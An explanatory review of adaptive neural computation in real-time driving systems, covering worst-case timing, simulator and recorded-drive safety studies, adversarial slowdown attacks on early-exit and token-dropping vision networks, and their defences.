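Adapting to the input does not always lengthen the worst-case running time. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) considers a vehicle that repeatedly checks whether its path is clear. If any check reports a hazard, the vehicle stops as quickly as it safely can. Otherwise, each check gives the probability that its "clear" is wrong, and the system runs more checks until the product of these probabilities is small enough.

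In their example, the product has to reach 10⁻⁹ within 8 units of time.

| Time for the check | Uncertainty, at worst | Uncertainty, typically at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 units | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 units | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

Running all three checks would take 9 units, which is too long. A fixed plan must use the 3-unit and 4-unit checks, because only that pair guarantees 10⁻⁹ in time, and it always takes 7 units. An adaptive plan starts with the 4-unit check. If that check's uncertainty is 10⁻⁶ or less, as it typically is, the 2-unit check is enough and the total is 6 units. Otherwise, the 3-unit check follows and the total is 7. The adaptive plan shortens the typical time without lengthening the longest time, because it replaces a check with a shorter one instead of adding an extra attempt.

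The plan depends on reliable uncertainty estimates. Each check needs an upper limit on its uncertainty that holds in all circumstances, which an ordinary confidence score does not provide. Multiplying the uncertainties also assumes that the errors are independent, so two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen would not justify a figure of 10⁻⁹.

### The pedestrian detector with a 33 ms deadline

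In the invented example, the car must react to a frame within 33 ms and the rest of the pipeline takes 12 ms. This leaves 21 ms for the detector, which is the limit the braking controller sets.

| | Static detector | Adaptive, early exit | Adaptive, full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Rest of the pipeline | 12 ms | 12 ms | 12 ms |
| Detector | 20 ms | 8 ms | 22 ms |
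| Total | 32 ms | 20 ms | 34 ms |

The adaptive version averages 24.2 ms, almost 8 ms less than the static one, but misses the deadline on 30 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, nine results are late every second. An algorithm that enforces the deadline would remove the exit and leave the static detector.

Changing the exit threshold cannot guarantee the deadline as long as any frame can take the full path. The higher threshold that limited added errors on hidden pedestrians let only 40 percent of frames stop early, so 60 percent would now be late. A lower threshold would make fewer frames late but add errors.

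The developer has to shorten the full path by at least 1 ms. If the exit branch took 1 ms instead of 2, the full path would take 21 ms and the total would be exactly 33 ms. Pruning the later layers could have the same effect. The developer could also run the exit branch on a second processor while the main network keeps running, as Khalilian and colleagues did. The two processors may then slow each other down by competing for memory.

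### Letting the clock stop the network

An anytime network produces usable predictions at several points as it runs, so the system can interrupt it when time runs out and use the latest one. Stopping then depends on the time available rather than the model's confidence, and the quality of the answer varies instead of the running time.

If a timer stops the adaptive pedestrian detector after 21 ms, every frame meets the deadline. But on the difficult 30 percent of frames, the final layer's prediction isn't ready until 22 ms, so the system has to use the exit's low-confidence answer from 8 ms, and the 13 ms of computation after the exit are wasted.

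A better rule checks the time before starting each part of the network. If t is the time already used, W the WCET of everything up to the next usable prediction and D the deadline, the network continues only if

t + W ≤ D

Suppose the other 12 ms of the pipeline all come before the detector. At the exit, 20 ms have passed and the remaining layers need 14 ms. Finishing them would bring the total to 34 ms, so the detector stops. If the earlier stages finished 2 ms sooner on some frame, the total would be 32 ms and the detector could continue. Even when there is time to continue, the network can stop early if its confidence is high.

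With this rule, only the computation up to the first exit must always finish before the deadline. For the detector, this takes 20 ms in total, which leaves 13 ms to spare. However, an answer that arrives on time may still be poor, and the poorest answers come on the frames that most needed the later layers, so the system still needs a fallback for those frames. In *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, an emergency handler takes over if the uncertainty is still too high at the deadline, and may stop the vehicle.

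Anytime networks also depend on later predictions being better than earlier ones, but overthinking can make the later ones worse. Abdelzaher and colleagues point out that the shared weights also have to work for every possible stopping point and are usually not the best for any of them. Using a separate network for each time budget avoids this compromise, but the system then has to pick a network before the input's difficulty is known, whereas running a cascade can reveal the difficulty along the way.

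On accelerators that run fixed sequences of operations, the system can stop the network only between sequences. Shorter sequences allow more precise control over when it stops but require more launches.

### How engineers establish a WCET

All of these guarantees depend on the worst-case execution times (WCETs). Wilhelm and colleagues describe two main ways to estimate a WCET. Static analysis calculates a bound from the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. Measurement involves running the program many times and recording how long it takes.

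Static analysis first finds the possible paths through the program and the number of times each loop can repeat. It then works out how long each piece of code can take, given the state of the processor's caches and pipelines, and adds up the times along the longest path. The first step is fairly easy for neural networks, because the layer sizes determine how often most loops repeat. In a network with early exits, the longest path is the one that runs to the end. Even the network with 24 gates and nearly 17 million paths can be bounded by adding the bounds for all its layers and gates, provided that each bound holds regardless of what ran before.

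The second step is much harder on an accelerator. Manufacturers publish few details of how their GPUs schedule work, and other programs may use the same memory. The chip may also lower its clock speed when it gets hot. Without a reliable model of this behaviour, engineers can't calculate a safe bound that is also tight enough to be useful, so they often rely on measured running times.

Developers can time the longest path through an adaptive network more easily than in ordinary software, where they may not know which input takes longest. Setting the exit threshold above 1 forces every input through the full path, which developers can then time while the computer is hot and busy with other tasks. Steps such as non-maximum suppression still need separate tests, because their running time depends on what the detector finds.

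Static networks also vary in running time. In tests by Abdelzaher and colleagues, each ResNet performed essentially the same operations on every photograph, yet most running times ranged from 0.75 to 1.5 times the mean. They attribute the variation to the hardware, and note that software that skips zeros can also make running time depend on the input.

| Network on the Jetson TX2 | Mean time | 95th percentile |
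|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.9 ms | 22.6 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 27.8 ms | 37.5 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 37.0 ms | 49.5 ms |
| ResNet-152 | 101.1 ms | 125.1 ms |

The static pedestrian detector is therefore safe only if 20 ms is its WCET. If 20 ms were its mean and its times varied as much as ResNet-152's, one frame in 20 would take about 25 ms or more. With the rest of the pipeline, those frames would take at least 37 ms and miss the 33 ms deadline.

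The case studies on cascades used the 95th percentile of running time in place of the worst-case execution time (WCET). Abdelzaher and colleagues say they were not trying to establish definitive WCETs and that a designer could use higher values. The algorithms remain valid, but the longest times they compute for these cascades are not guaranteed limits. The cascade with ResNet-50 had only half a millisecond to spare, so it could miss its 300 ms deadline whenever ResNet-50 ran slightly slower than its 95th percentile and the fallback classifier needed its full 250 ms.

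Using the longest measured time instead would be better, but it would not prove that no run could take longer. Suppose a developer times 50,000 runs and none is late. If the runs are independent, the true rate of late runs could still be as high as 3 in 50,000, at 95 percent confidence. At 30 frames a second, that would be one late frame about every nine minutes. Even this limit applies only to the test conditions, and a hotter day or a software update could change the running times.

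A developer who can't prove a bound on running time for the accelerator can add a timer on a separate processor. If the detector's output is not ready in time, the timer starts the fallback. The timer must leave enough time for the fallback to finish before the deadline, so the developer still needs to know the fallback's worst-case execution time. However, the fallback can be much simpler code on a more predictable processor.

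## Does varying the computation make automated driving safer or less safe?

Varying the computation can make automated driving safer if it prevents late commands and keeps the detail the car needs. It can also cause collisions that the full network would have avoided. The evidence for both effects comes from simulators and recorded drives, and none of the studies measured crash rates on real roads.

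### Late answers and hasty answers

A driving command always responds to a scene that has already changed. If a car travels at speed v and a command takes effect L seconds after the camera took the picture, the car has moved vL metres in the meantime. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v² / (2a) + vL

where a is the deceleration during braking. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 7.5 m/s², the car needs 15 m to stop, plus 1.5 m for every 100 ms of delay.

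By this formula, the invented pedestrian detector's delay hardly matters, because on slow frames its result arrives 1 ms after the deadline and the car travels 1.5 cm in that time. But if the braking controller discards late results and waits for the next frame, braking is delayed by another 33 ms, in which the car travels half a metre. Consecutive frames look alike, so slow frames tend to follow one another, and each one adds to the delay.

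Delay also affects steering. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun measured its effects in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network turns pictures from one camera directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the commands moved the car and so changed the next picture.

With up to 100 ms of artificial delay, the car completed at least 92 percent of its runs and collided in at most a quarter of them. With 200 ms, it completed at most 8 percent and collided in at least 83 percent. The car may have done worse because it corrected its steering for a position it had already left, so its errors grew. This is a more likely cause than the extra stopping distance, which is too short to explain the difference. The car also received new commands less often, because Weng and Yun made the interval between commands as long as the delay.

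The same study shows a drawback of making the network faster by shrinking the picture. Reducing the picture to three quarters of its width and height removes 44 percent of the pixels. When Weng and Yun did this without changing the delay, the car ran many more red lights but crossed lane markings about as often as before. Traffic lights are small in the picture, so the loss of detail affects them most.

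The best amount of computation depends on the vehicle's speed. *TimelyNet* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a driving network that took 45 and 104 ms to run. The 104 ms version followed its route more closely when driving at up to 5 m/s, and the 45 ms version did so at up to 15 m/s.

### The case for adapting

The best argument for adaptive computation as a safety measure is that it lets a car use a larger network whenever there is time. A fixed network has to be fast enough for the car's highest speed and its computer's busiest moments. A developer who wants every answer on time must therefore choose a small network, and the car has to rely on it even at low speed, when there is time to run a larger one.

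The 2024 position paper *Savvy*, by Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, argues that driving systems put precision ahead of timeliness, although a car benefits more from detecting an obstacle early than from identifying exactly what it is too late. In the proposed design, a supervisory controller gives each module a time limit, and the module adjusts its neural network to meet it. If the module doesn't finish in time, the controller starts a predefined safe action, such as braking.

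One example is a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors detected her 6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car had to brake until 1.3 seconds before the impact.

The crash is a good argument for slowing down before the software has identified an obstacle, but a weaker one for adaptive computation. A network that takes 100 ms could have run 47 times between the detection and the decision to brake, so slow inference is unlikely to have caused the delay. The car's emergency braking was also inactive. A static network could trigger braking for an unidentified obstacle just as well. *Savvy* contains no experiments that would resolve this.

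In a master's thesis, *Beyond All-or-Nothing Perception*, Guenfoudi (2026) tested a similar idea on about 10,000 simulated sequences of dangerous situations. The systems gave a rough answer first and refined it if time allowed. Of three cascades, the one with early exits performed best. Under all five sets of priorities, it outperformed a cascade with a separate model for each level of detail. However, the test scored only what the systems recognised in time and did not use their answers to steer a car.

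Weng and Yun's closed-loop tests provide more direct evidence. Their adaptive car uses the reduced picture until it comes within 5 m of a traffic light, then uses the full picture until it is more than 15 m away. The table compares it with cars that always use one resolution.

| Longest delay allowed | Picture and delay | Runs with a collision, of 12 | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Reduced, 50 ms | 2 | 42 |
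| 100 ms | Switching, 50 or 100 ms | 0 | 15 |
| 100 ms | Full, 100 ms | 1 | 14 |
| 150 ms | Reduced, 100 ms | 3 | 43 |
| 150 ms | Switching, 100 or 150 ms | 0 | 17 |
| 150 ms | Full, 150 ms | 7 | 18 |

The adaptive car ran about as few red lights as the car with the full picture. At the longer delay, it avoided the collisions that the full picture's constant 150 ms delay seems to have caused. That difference of 7 collisions in 12 runs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other differences in collisions easily could be. A car that collides in 22 percent of runs would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 12 runs without a collision.

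The switching rule is easier to apply in a simulator, which provides the exact position of every traffic light. Weng and Yun suggest that a map could provide these positions in a real car. They also set the delays themselves, so the results don't show how long the network would take on a car's computer.

### SlackDrive chooses a budget from recent latency

*SlackDrive* controls a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Before each step, it adjusts the model's computation to the load on the car's computer, and it saves time by having the model process fewer image tokens.

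Before deployment, the developer measures the normal running time L₀(b) and the average planning quality of each budget b. After each step, the controller divides the measured running time by the normal time for the budget it used. A ratio of 1.5 means that the step took 50 percent longer than normal. The controller keeps a running average μ of these ratios and an estimate σ of how much they vary. A budget b is acceptable if

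L₀(b) × (μ + κσ) ≤ τ

where τ is the time limit and κ sets the safety margin. The controller chooses the acceptable budget with the best average quality, or the fastest budget if none is acceptable.

Suppose the limit is 130 ms and μ + κσ is 1.4. A budget of 432 tokens normally takes 84 ms, so the estimate is 118 ms and the budget is acceptable. If μ + κσ rises to 1.7, the estimate becomes 143 ms, which is over the limit. The controller must then use a smaller budget, such as 135 tokens, which normally takes 54 ms and is now estimated to take 92 ms.

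Because the controller only has estimates of μ and σ from earlier steps, the researchers tuned κ on recorded running times, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of late plans. If μ and σ were the exact mean and standard deviation of the next ratio, a standard inequality would guarantee a share below δ for κ = √((1 − δ)/δ), or about 4.4 for a 5 percent limit.

*SlackDrive* tests its method on 4,966 recorded scenes while replaying a sequence of changing computer loads. The planning score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, traffic-light violations, progress and other criteria. A plan that misses the time limit scores 0. At a limit of 130 ms, the paper reports a score of 76.71, compared with 63.03 for the best baseline. A separate experiment at the same limit gives lower scores but a similar gain, from 52.95 to 68.39.

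The gain was only 1.6 to 4.8 points at limits from 180 to 340 ms. At 180 ms, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 95.2 to 95.8 percent. The method beat the best fixed budget under five of six load patterns. It did worse when the load had sudden, unpredictable spikes, because recent latency then does not predict latency at the next step.

Fewer than 1 percent of plans were late at limits of 130 ms or more. If the car made a plan every 130 ms, a rate of 1 percent would still mean a late plan about every 13 seconds. Under tighter limits, late plans became much more common because planning could exceed the limit even with the smallest budget.

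The researchers also compared fixed budgets, without a time limit, on 10,439 scenes. Full computation gave a better plan than 432 tokens in 28 percent of scenes and a worse one in 19 percent. In the other 53 percent, the scores differed by less than one point. Full computation had a much clearer advantage in avoiding at-fault collisions. In 352 scenes, only the plan with 432 tokens led to one, while in 26 scenes only the full model's plan did.

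| Budget | Normal running time | Mean planning score | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 tokens | 54 ms | 62.9 | about 1,560 (15%) |
| 432 tokens | 84 ms | 81.2 | about 500 (5%) |
| Full | 226 ms | 88.5 | about 175 (2%) |

These figures explain the large gain at 130 ms. The best baseline there scores the same as a fixed budget of 135 tokens, which is fast enough but often produces dangerous plans. *SlackDrive* can use more tokens whenever the load allows. But a developer who could reserve enough computing time for 432 tokens at every step would score about 81 without varying the number of tokens.

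The token budget depends on the computer's load, not the difficulty of the scene, so the model may have to plan with fewer tokens just when a cyclist appears between parked cars. In the test, the load came from a separate recording unrelated to the scenes. In a real car, a crowded crossing might also increase the load from other programs, so the budget could be cut most in the hardest scenes.

### Speed, maps and routes as triggers

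Chen and colleagues give the network a deadline equal to the time the car takes to travel 1 m, up to a maximum of 100 ms. At a steady 15 m/s, the deadline is 67 ms. TimelyNet then takes 2.5 ms to select a part of a large network that should finish in time. Depending on the part selected, the whole driving system takes 41 to 84 ms.

In closed-loop tests, a car using TimelyNet drove a 500 m route in the CARLA simulator ten times, at up to 15 m/s. It missed 2 to 4 percent of its deadlines and was in the wrong lane for 4 percent of the distance. With the full network, the car was in the wrong lane for 21 percent of the distance and hit a wall once. TimelyNet had no collisions, but neither did the smallest version of the network or three of the four fixed networks, so the test shows no advantage over a small fixed network in avoiding collisions.

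TimelyNet's rule also selects the smallest networks at the highest speeds, when missing a pedestrian is most dangerous. The route test measured how well the car stayed on course, so it provides little evidence about whether a smaller network detects pedestrians less reliably.

In *Nav-EE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a map to choose how many layers of a vision-language model to run. They first measured how many of its 32 layers each task needs to match the full model's accuracy. One model needed 14 layers to recognise vehicles, up to 18 for pedestrians and 25 for traffic lights. When the map shows a traffic light ahead, the system runs 25 layers.

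On recorded images, accuracy on traffic lights rose from 52 to 77 percent. Stopping after a fixed share of the layers, whatever the task, reduced accuracy to 38 percent. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy on pedestrians in unusual scenes rose from 67 to 100 percent. This may overstate the improvement, because if every test image in this category showed a pedestrian, a layer that always answered "pedestrian" would also score 100 percent. When the car is driving, the map can show where a crossing is, but not that someone is about to step into the road elsewhere.

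*DeeAD* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) stops a 32-layer driving model early if its planned path is close enough to a reference path, such as a navigation route. With a tolerance of 2 m, mean latency fell from 381 to 270 ms, but the average path error rose from 0.67 to 1.13 m. The predicted collision rate barely changed in the main results, from 0.47 to 0.45 percent, but it was 0.60 percent in an additional test with the same tolerance.

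A stricter tolerance of 0.5 m reduced latency only to 322 ms but lowered both path error and predicted collisions. Adapting to the scene also led to fewer predicted collisions than always stopping at the same layer. The predicted collision rate was 0.44 percent with a tolerance of 1 m, compared with 1.07 percent for a fixed exit that took about the same time.

The stopping rule is dangerous if the reference is only a route from a map, because that route doesn't account for a child who has just run into the road. A plan to continue straight ahead would pass the check, while a plan to swerve around the child might fail it and need more computation. A tolerance of 2 m is also large, given that Chen and colleagues count a deviation of more than 0.8 m as driving in the wrong lane. Checking the path also takes time, and latency rises to 440 ms when no early exit succeeds.

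*You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (Kuhse, Teper and colleagues, 2025) describes an anytime object detector that stops at an outside signal, such as a timer. With 15 partial exits, its final score on everyday photographs was 67.3, compared with 67.6 without them. A rearranged version gave better early results but a lower final score of 65.7.

On a GPU, Kuhse and colleagues can stop the detector only between separately launched pieces, and splitting it into pieces makes a complete run slower. The detector also has to run every exit it reaches and discard most of the results, unless the system can wait briefly after the stop signal for it to run a single exit.

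### What simulations and recorded drives can show

| System | What leads to less computation | Closed-loop test | Safety outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SlackDrive* | Recent steps were slow | No | Predicted collisions and traffic violations |
| *TimelyNet* | The car is moving or accelerating faster | Yes | Missed deadlines, wrong-lane driving, collisions |
| Weng and Yun's model | No traffic light is near | Yes | Collisions, red lights run, lane crossings |
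| *DeeAD* | The planned path is close to the reference | No | Path error, predicted collisions |
| *Nav-EE* | The map indicates a task that needs fewer layers | No | None, only recognition accuracy |
| *AnytimeYOLO* | An outside signal interrupts the detector | No | None, only detection accuracy |

Recorded drives let researchers compare a reduced network with the full one on the same thousands of scenes. *SlackDrive* used this method to show that cutting computation caused far more predicted collisions than it prevented. But the recorded images don't change in response to the network's plans, so these tests can't show whether a small steering error would push the car further off course or whether a faster response would give it more room to stop.

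The tests on recorded data also treat time too simply. DeeAD's path errors and predicted collisions would be the same if the model took twice as long, so they can show whether stopping early makes the plans worse but not whether answering sooner makes driving safer. *SlackDrive* counts time, but gives full credit to a plan that takes 129 ms and none to one that takes 131 ms. In a real car, the slightly late plan might still be useful, or the car might continue with its previous plan.

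Closed-loop simulation captures both effects, but the two studies that used it were small. Weng and Yun made 12 runs per configuration, and Chen and colleagues repeated a single route. Results from a few simulated streets may not carry over to other roads, weather or cameras.

Both studies also set the amount of computation based on the car's speed or location. Neither tested a network that stops computing early when it is confident, so they provide no evidence about how often a confident mistake at an early exit, such as missing a pedestrian behind a van, would lead to a crash.

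Of the six systems, only Nav-EE ran in a real vehicle, a test car with open-source driving software. Recognition time fell from 0.61 seconds to 0.30 for other vehicles and 0.49 for traffic lights. Hu and colleagues reported no driving outcomes from this test. Little information about commercial systems is public. Shoker and colleagues left Tesla, Waymo, Cruise and a Huawei-backed car out of their comparison of designs because those architectures are not public.

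## Can an attacker force the network to do all the work?

An attacker who knows an adaptive network's weights and can alter its inputs can make it do nearly all its work on almost every input. Attackers who know less usually remove only part of the energy saving. The attacks on early exits, layer skipping and token dropping described here all change digital images, and none has yet worked through a camera.

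### Keeping the confidence low

If a small change to an image keeps the confidence below the threshold at every early exit, the image takes the full path. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, state the attacker's aim in general form. Let C(x) be the cost of processing input x, in operations, time or energy. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes

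C(x + δ) as large as possible, while no pixel changes by more than ε

Such changes exist because the network controls its computation with scores that vary smoothly with the pixels, such as the confidence at an exit, the gate before a layer and the importance score of a token. An attacker who knows the network can calculate which small changes push these scores in the desired direction, as in attacks that aim to cause a wrong prediction.

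The prediction can stay the same, so monitoring accuracy alone can miss the attack. For example, if the probability of "pedestrian" falls from 0.95 to 0.6, a hypothetical pedestrian detector still reports a pedestrian, but later.

A slowdown attack on the exit can't make the network do more computation than the full path requires. If the developer has shown that the full path always meets the deadline, the attack can't make the detector late, because that worst-case bound also covers hostile images. The car still loses the energy it would have saved by exiting early.

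### DeepSloth

ILFO (2020) was the first attack of this kind. It targeted networks that skip layers or stop processing some image regions early, and used their intermediate outputs to estimate how much energy an input would consume. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, it made these networks perform up to 100 percent of the operations they would otherwise have saved.

*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to early exits with an attack called DeepSloth. It pushes the prediction at every exit towards equal probabilities for all classes, so it works whether the stopping rule uses confidence or entropy.

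The researchers measured the benefit of early exits with a score called efficacy, which is the area under a plot of the share of images that have left the network against the fraction of the full computation used. A score near 1 means most images leave almost immediately, and 0 means the network never uses its early exits. The researchers set the thresholds so that the network lost at most 5 percent of its best accuracy, and they let the attack change each pixel by up to 3 percent of the brightness range. The table shows the results before and after the attack for two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes.

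| Network | Exits | Efficacy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Efficacy, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 6 | 0.89 → 0.06 | 85% → 17% | 0.64 → 0.06 | 55% → 7% |
| VGG-16 | 14 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 88% → 13% | 0.39 → 0.00 | 57% → 2% |
| MobileNet | 14 | 0.83 → 0.01 | 87% → 12% | 0.42 → 0.02 | 57% → 6% |
| ResNet-56 | 27 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 87% → 19% | 0.25 → 0.00 | 51% → 7% |

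The attack removed 90 to 100 percent of the benefit in every case. It also ruined the predictions, which would make it easy to notice. But when Hong and colleagues adjusted the attack to favour the correct class slightly, VGG-16 still classified 81 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, while its efficacy was only 0.02.

Ordinary attacks, which aim only at a wrong prediction, often shortened running time. One of them raised VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.85 while cutting its accuracy to 10 percent, because the early exits gave wrong answers with high confidence. A developer who checks only predictions or only running time can therefore miss one of the two kinds of attack.

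#### From the device to the cloud

Hong and colleagues also split MSDNet between a small device and a remote server. The device runs the network up to its first exit and sends the image to the server only if that exit has low confidence. A round trip to a nearby server takes about 11 ms.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to the server, normally | 5% | 67% |
| Images sent to the server, under attack | 96% | 99.97% |
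| Average latency, normally | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
| Average latency, under attack | about 11 ms | about 11 ms |

These averages match the share of images sent multiplied by 11 ms, so they seem to leave out the time for the computation itself.

The paper's summary gives the increase in latency as 1.5 to 5 times, but Gu and colleagues point out that this is relative to the roughly 2 ms the attacker spends altering each image, not to normal latency. Latency rises by about 10.5 ms on CIFAR-10, roughly 5 times the attacker's 2 ms, and by about 3.6 ms on Tiny ImageNet, roughly 2 times. Compared with normal latency, it rises about 20-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet.

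The comparison with the attacker's effort is useful for an online service, where an attack is more attractive if it makes the victim do more work than the attacker. It is little help in judging danger on the road, since somebody who wants to cause a crash may be willing to use far more computing time than the car loses.

### Layer skipping and token dropping

Later attacks on layer skipping were more general than ILFO. GradAuto (2022) works on networks that vary their width as well as their depth, where ILFO was unstable. Gu and colleagues report that GradAuto restored, on average, about 100 percent of the operations these networks had saved.

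An attack on one kind of adaptive network can also affect another. Hong and colleagues tested SkipNet, which skips layers and has no early exits, on images they had altered to slow down MSDNet. SkipNet's average computational saving fell from about 50 to 32 percent, and its accuracy fell from 94 to 37 percent.

Vision transformers that drop tokens are vulnerable too. In SlowFormer, an attack published in 2024, the attacker pastes a single small patch onto every image in the same place. *DeSparsify* (2024) describes an attack that calculates a separate faint change for each image. Goyal and colleagues compared the published results for three methods of dropping tokens. The full transformer performs 4.60 billion operations per image.

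| Method | Operations, normally | With patch | With separate changes | Saving removed (patch / separate changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 billion | 4.60 billion | 4.60 billion | 100% / 100% |
| ATS | 3.10 billion | 4.00 billion | 4.20 billion | 60% / 73% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 billion | 3.20 billion | 3.27 billion | 40% / 43% |

Some mechanisms are easier for an attacker to manipulate than others. A-ViT uses a single neuron to give each token a score that grows from layer to layer, and drops the token when the score is high enough. AdaViT uses small decision networks to switch off tokens and parts of layers. Even under attack, AdaViT uses less computation than A-ViT does normally, so a large saving that an attacker can partly remove may still be better than a small one.

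The separate changes reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 percent. The patch reduced it by 76 to 78 percent, although an attacker can also design a patch to preserve the predictions.

Gu and colleagues report that *DeSparsify* raises the number of operations by 44 to 100 percent. The figures in the table suggest that this range is the share of the saving that the attack removes. The number of operations rises by only 24 to 45 percent.

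Operation counts are again a poor guide to the effect on hardware. For one version of the *DeSparsify* attack, Goyal and colleagues cite 72 percent more energy and 37 percent more memory, but only about 8 percent fewer images per second. This attack would therefore harm a battery-powered device much more than one with a tight deadline.

### What the attacker has to know and control

Most of these results assume that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacks that alter inputs to increase running time or energy use, on both adaptive and ordinary networks. Sixteen require this full knowledge of the network.

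Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of different levels of attacker access in *GateDrain*. They attacked a cascade of two image classifiers, with a small one on a device and a large one in the cloud. The small one takes 1.30 ms and the large one 27.4 ms. The cascade sends an image to the cloud if the small model's two highest class probabilities differ by less than 0.72.

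| What the attacker has | Images sent to the cloud |
|---|---|
| No attack | 46.3% |
| A substitute model, but no access to the real one | 69.4% |
| One reusable change for all images, calculated in advance | 78.8% |
| Only the decision to use the cloud or not, seen up to 31 times per image | 88.5% |
| Full access to the small model | 99.9% |

The reusable change used a different set of test images, of which 45.9 percent went to the cloud without an attack.

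An attacker with full access could send at least 99.9 percent of images to the cloud by changing each pixel by one brightness step out of 255. Random noise needed 16 steps to send 91 percent. At least 99.9 percent of images still went to the cloud when the stopping rule used the top probability or the entropy.

An attacker who can choose the images may not need to alter them. Nearly half of the ordinary test images already went to the cloud, so an attacker who knew which ones could submit only those. Someone could attack a car in a similar way by placing something naturally confusing in its view.

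An attacker without access to the real network can train a similar one as a substitute, use it to calculate how to alter images, and hope that the altered images also work on the real network. Hong and colleagues found that they often do, but with a much weaker effect. Images altered for MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, while images altered for VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. When the attacker knew the architecture and half of the training data, VGG-16's efficacy fell to 0.45, but it fell only to 0.66 when the attacker had a tenth of the data.

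An attacker who can only query a network can still increase its energy use. EREBA (2022) learns to predict the network's energy use, then searches for inputs with a high predicted value. It reports energy increases of up to 2,000 percent. The attacker needs many attempts, which are easier to make on an online service than on a passing car, but somebody who buys the same model of car could experiment on it in private.

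**Physical patches.** A patch on a billboard would be the most worrying attack for driving, because the attacker would need no access to the car's computer. SlowFormer's patch covers as little as 2 percent of the image, but it was pasted into digital images at a fixed position. On a road, its size, angle and lighting would change from frame to frame. Goyal and colleagues describe physical attacks on token dropping as unexplored, and Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues did not test whether their changes still work after the image is captured by a camera, compressed or resized.

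Physical slowdown attacks exist for other parts of a driving system. Gu and colleagues' survey lists two that project patterns into the scene to make a detector report many objects that aren't there. One caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds and the other caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The attacks overload non-maximum suppression and object tracking between frames, so a detector with static layers is vulnerable too. They show that light reaching a camera can slow down a perception system, but not that it can keep an early exit's confidence low.

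An attacker who supplies some of the training data, or trains the network for a customer, can build the slowdown into the weights. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list two such attacks on early exits, one that needs only partial control of the training and one that needs full control. Both slow the network on ordinary images, so the input contains nothing suspicious. A developer could discover the slowdown by measuring how many clean images leave early. That measurement would not reveal a backdoor, which raises energy use only when the image contains a particular trigger. Researchers have demonstrated such a backdoor in ordinary image classifiers. The trigger makes more neurons active, so hardware can skip fewer zeros.

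### Defences and what they cost

#### Adversarial training

The standard defence against altered images is to train on them. Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 on images altered to cause wrong predictions and then added exits, which they trained on different kinds of attack. The table gives efficacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training of the exits | Normal images | Images altered by DeepSloth |
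|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training of network or exits | 0.77, 89% | 0.01, 13% |
| On attacks that cause wrong predictions | 0.61, 72% | 0.33, 70% |
| On DeepSloth | 0.74, 72% | 0.44, 67% |
| On both | 0.61, 73% | 0.33, 70% |

Training on DeepSloth preserved most of the saving on normal images and more than half of it under attack. However, accuracy on normal images fell by 17 points, far more than early exits usually reduce it. The network was also less resistant to some attacks that cause wrong predictions. A developer who needs accuracy above all would do better to remove the early exits than to defend them this way.

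For token dropping, training on a changing pool of patches reduced the share of A-ViT's saving that SlowFormer removed from 100 to 34 percent.

#### Limiting the tokens or lowering the threshold

Another defence for vision transformers limits how many tokens each layer may process, based on the average number used for normal images. With this limit, the *DeSparsify* attack removed only 5 percent of the saving for ATS instead of 73 percent, 4 percent for AdaViT instead of 43, and 37 percent for A-ViT instead of 100. The defence doesn't need to detect the attack, but the limit also applies to unaltered images. An image of a crowded crossing may need more tokens than average, and the network would then have to discard some of them.

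A lower exit threshold also makes the network harder to slow down, because the attacker has to reduce its confidence further. On CIFAR-10, a single reusable change lowered MobileNet's efficacy from 0.83 to 0.73 at the higher thresholds, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 at the lower ones. The lower thresholds reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87 to 79 percent. They gave almost no protection against changes calculated for each image, which still cut efficacy to 0.06.

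#### Cleaning the input

Compression, blurring or added noise can destroy an attacker's calculated changes to an image before it reaches the network. DefQ, a defence built into a camera's JPEG compression, removes the frequencies that DeepSloth typically alters. Gu and colleagues report that DefQ brought the share of images leaving the network early back to at least 85 percent.

*GateDrain* casts doubt on the expectation of DefQ's designers that such methods would withstand attackers who know about them. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested 12 ways of cleaning images, including JPEG compression, noise and blurring, though not DefQ itself. Against an attacker who didn't know about the cleaning, the most effective setting still left 85.6 percent of images going to the cloud. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, at least 99.8 percent went to the cloud with every method.

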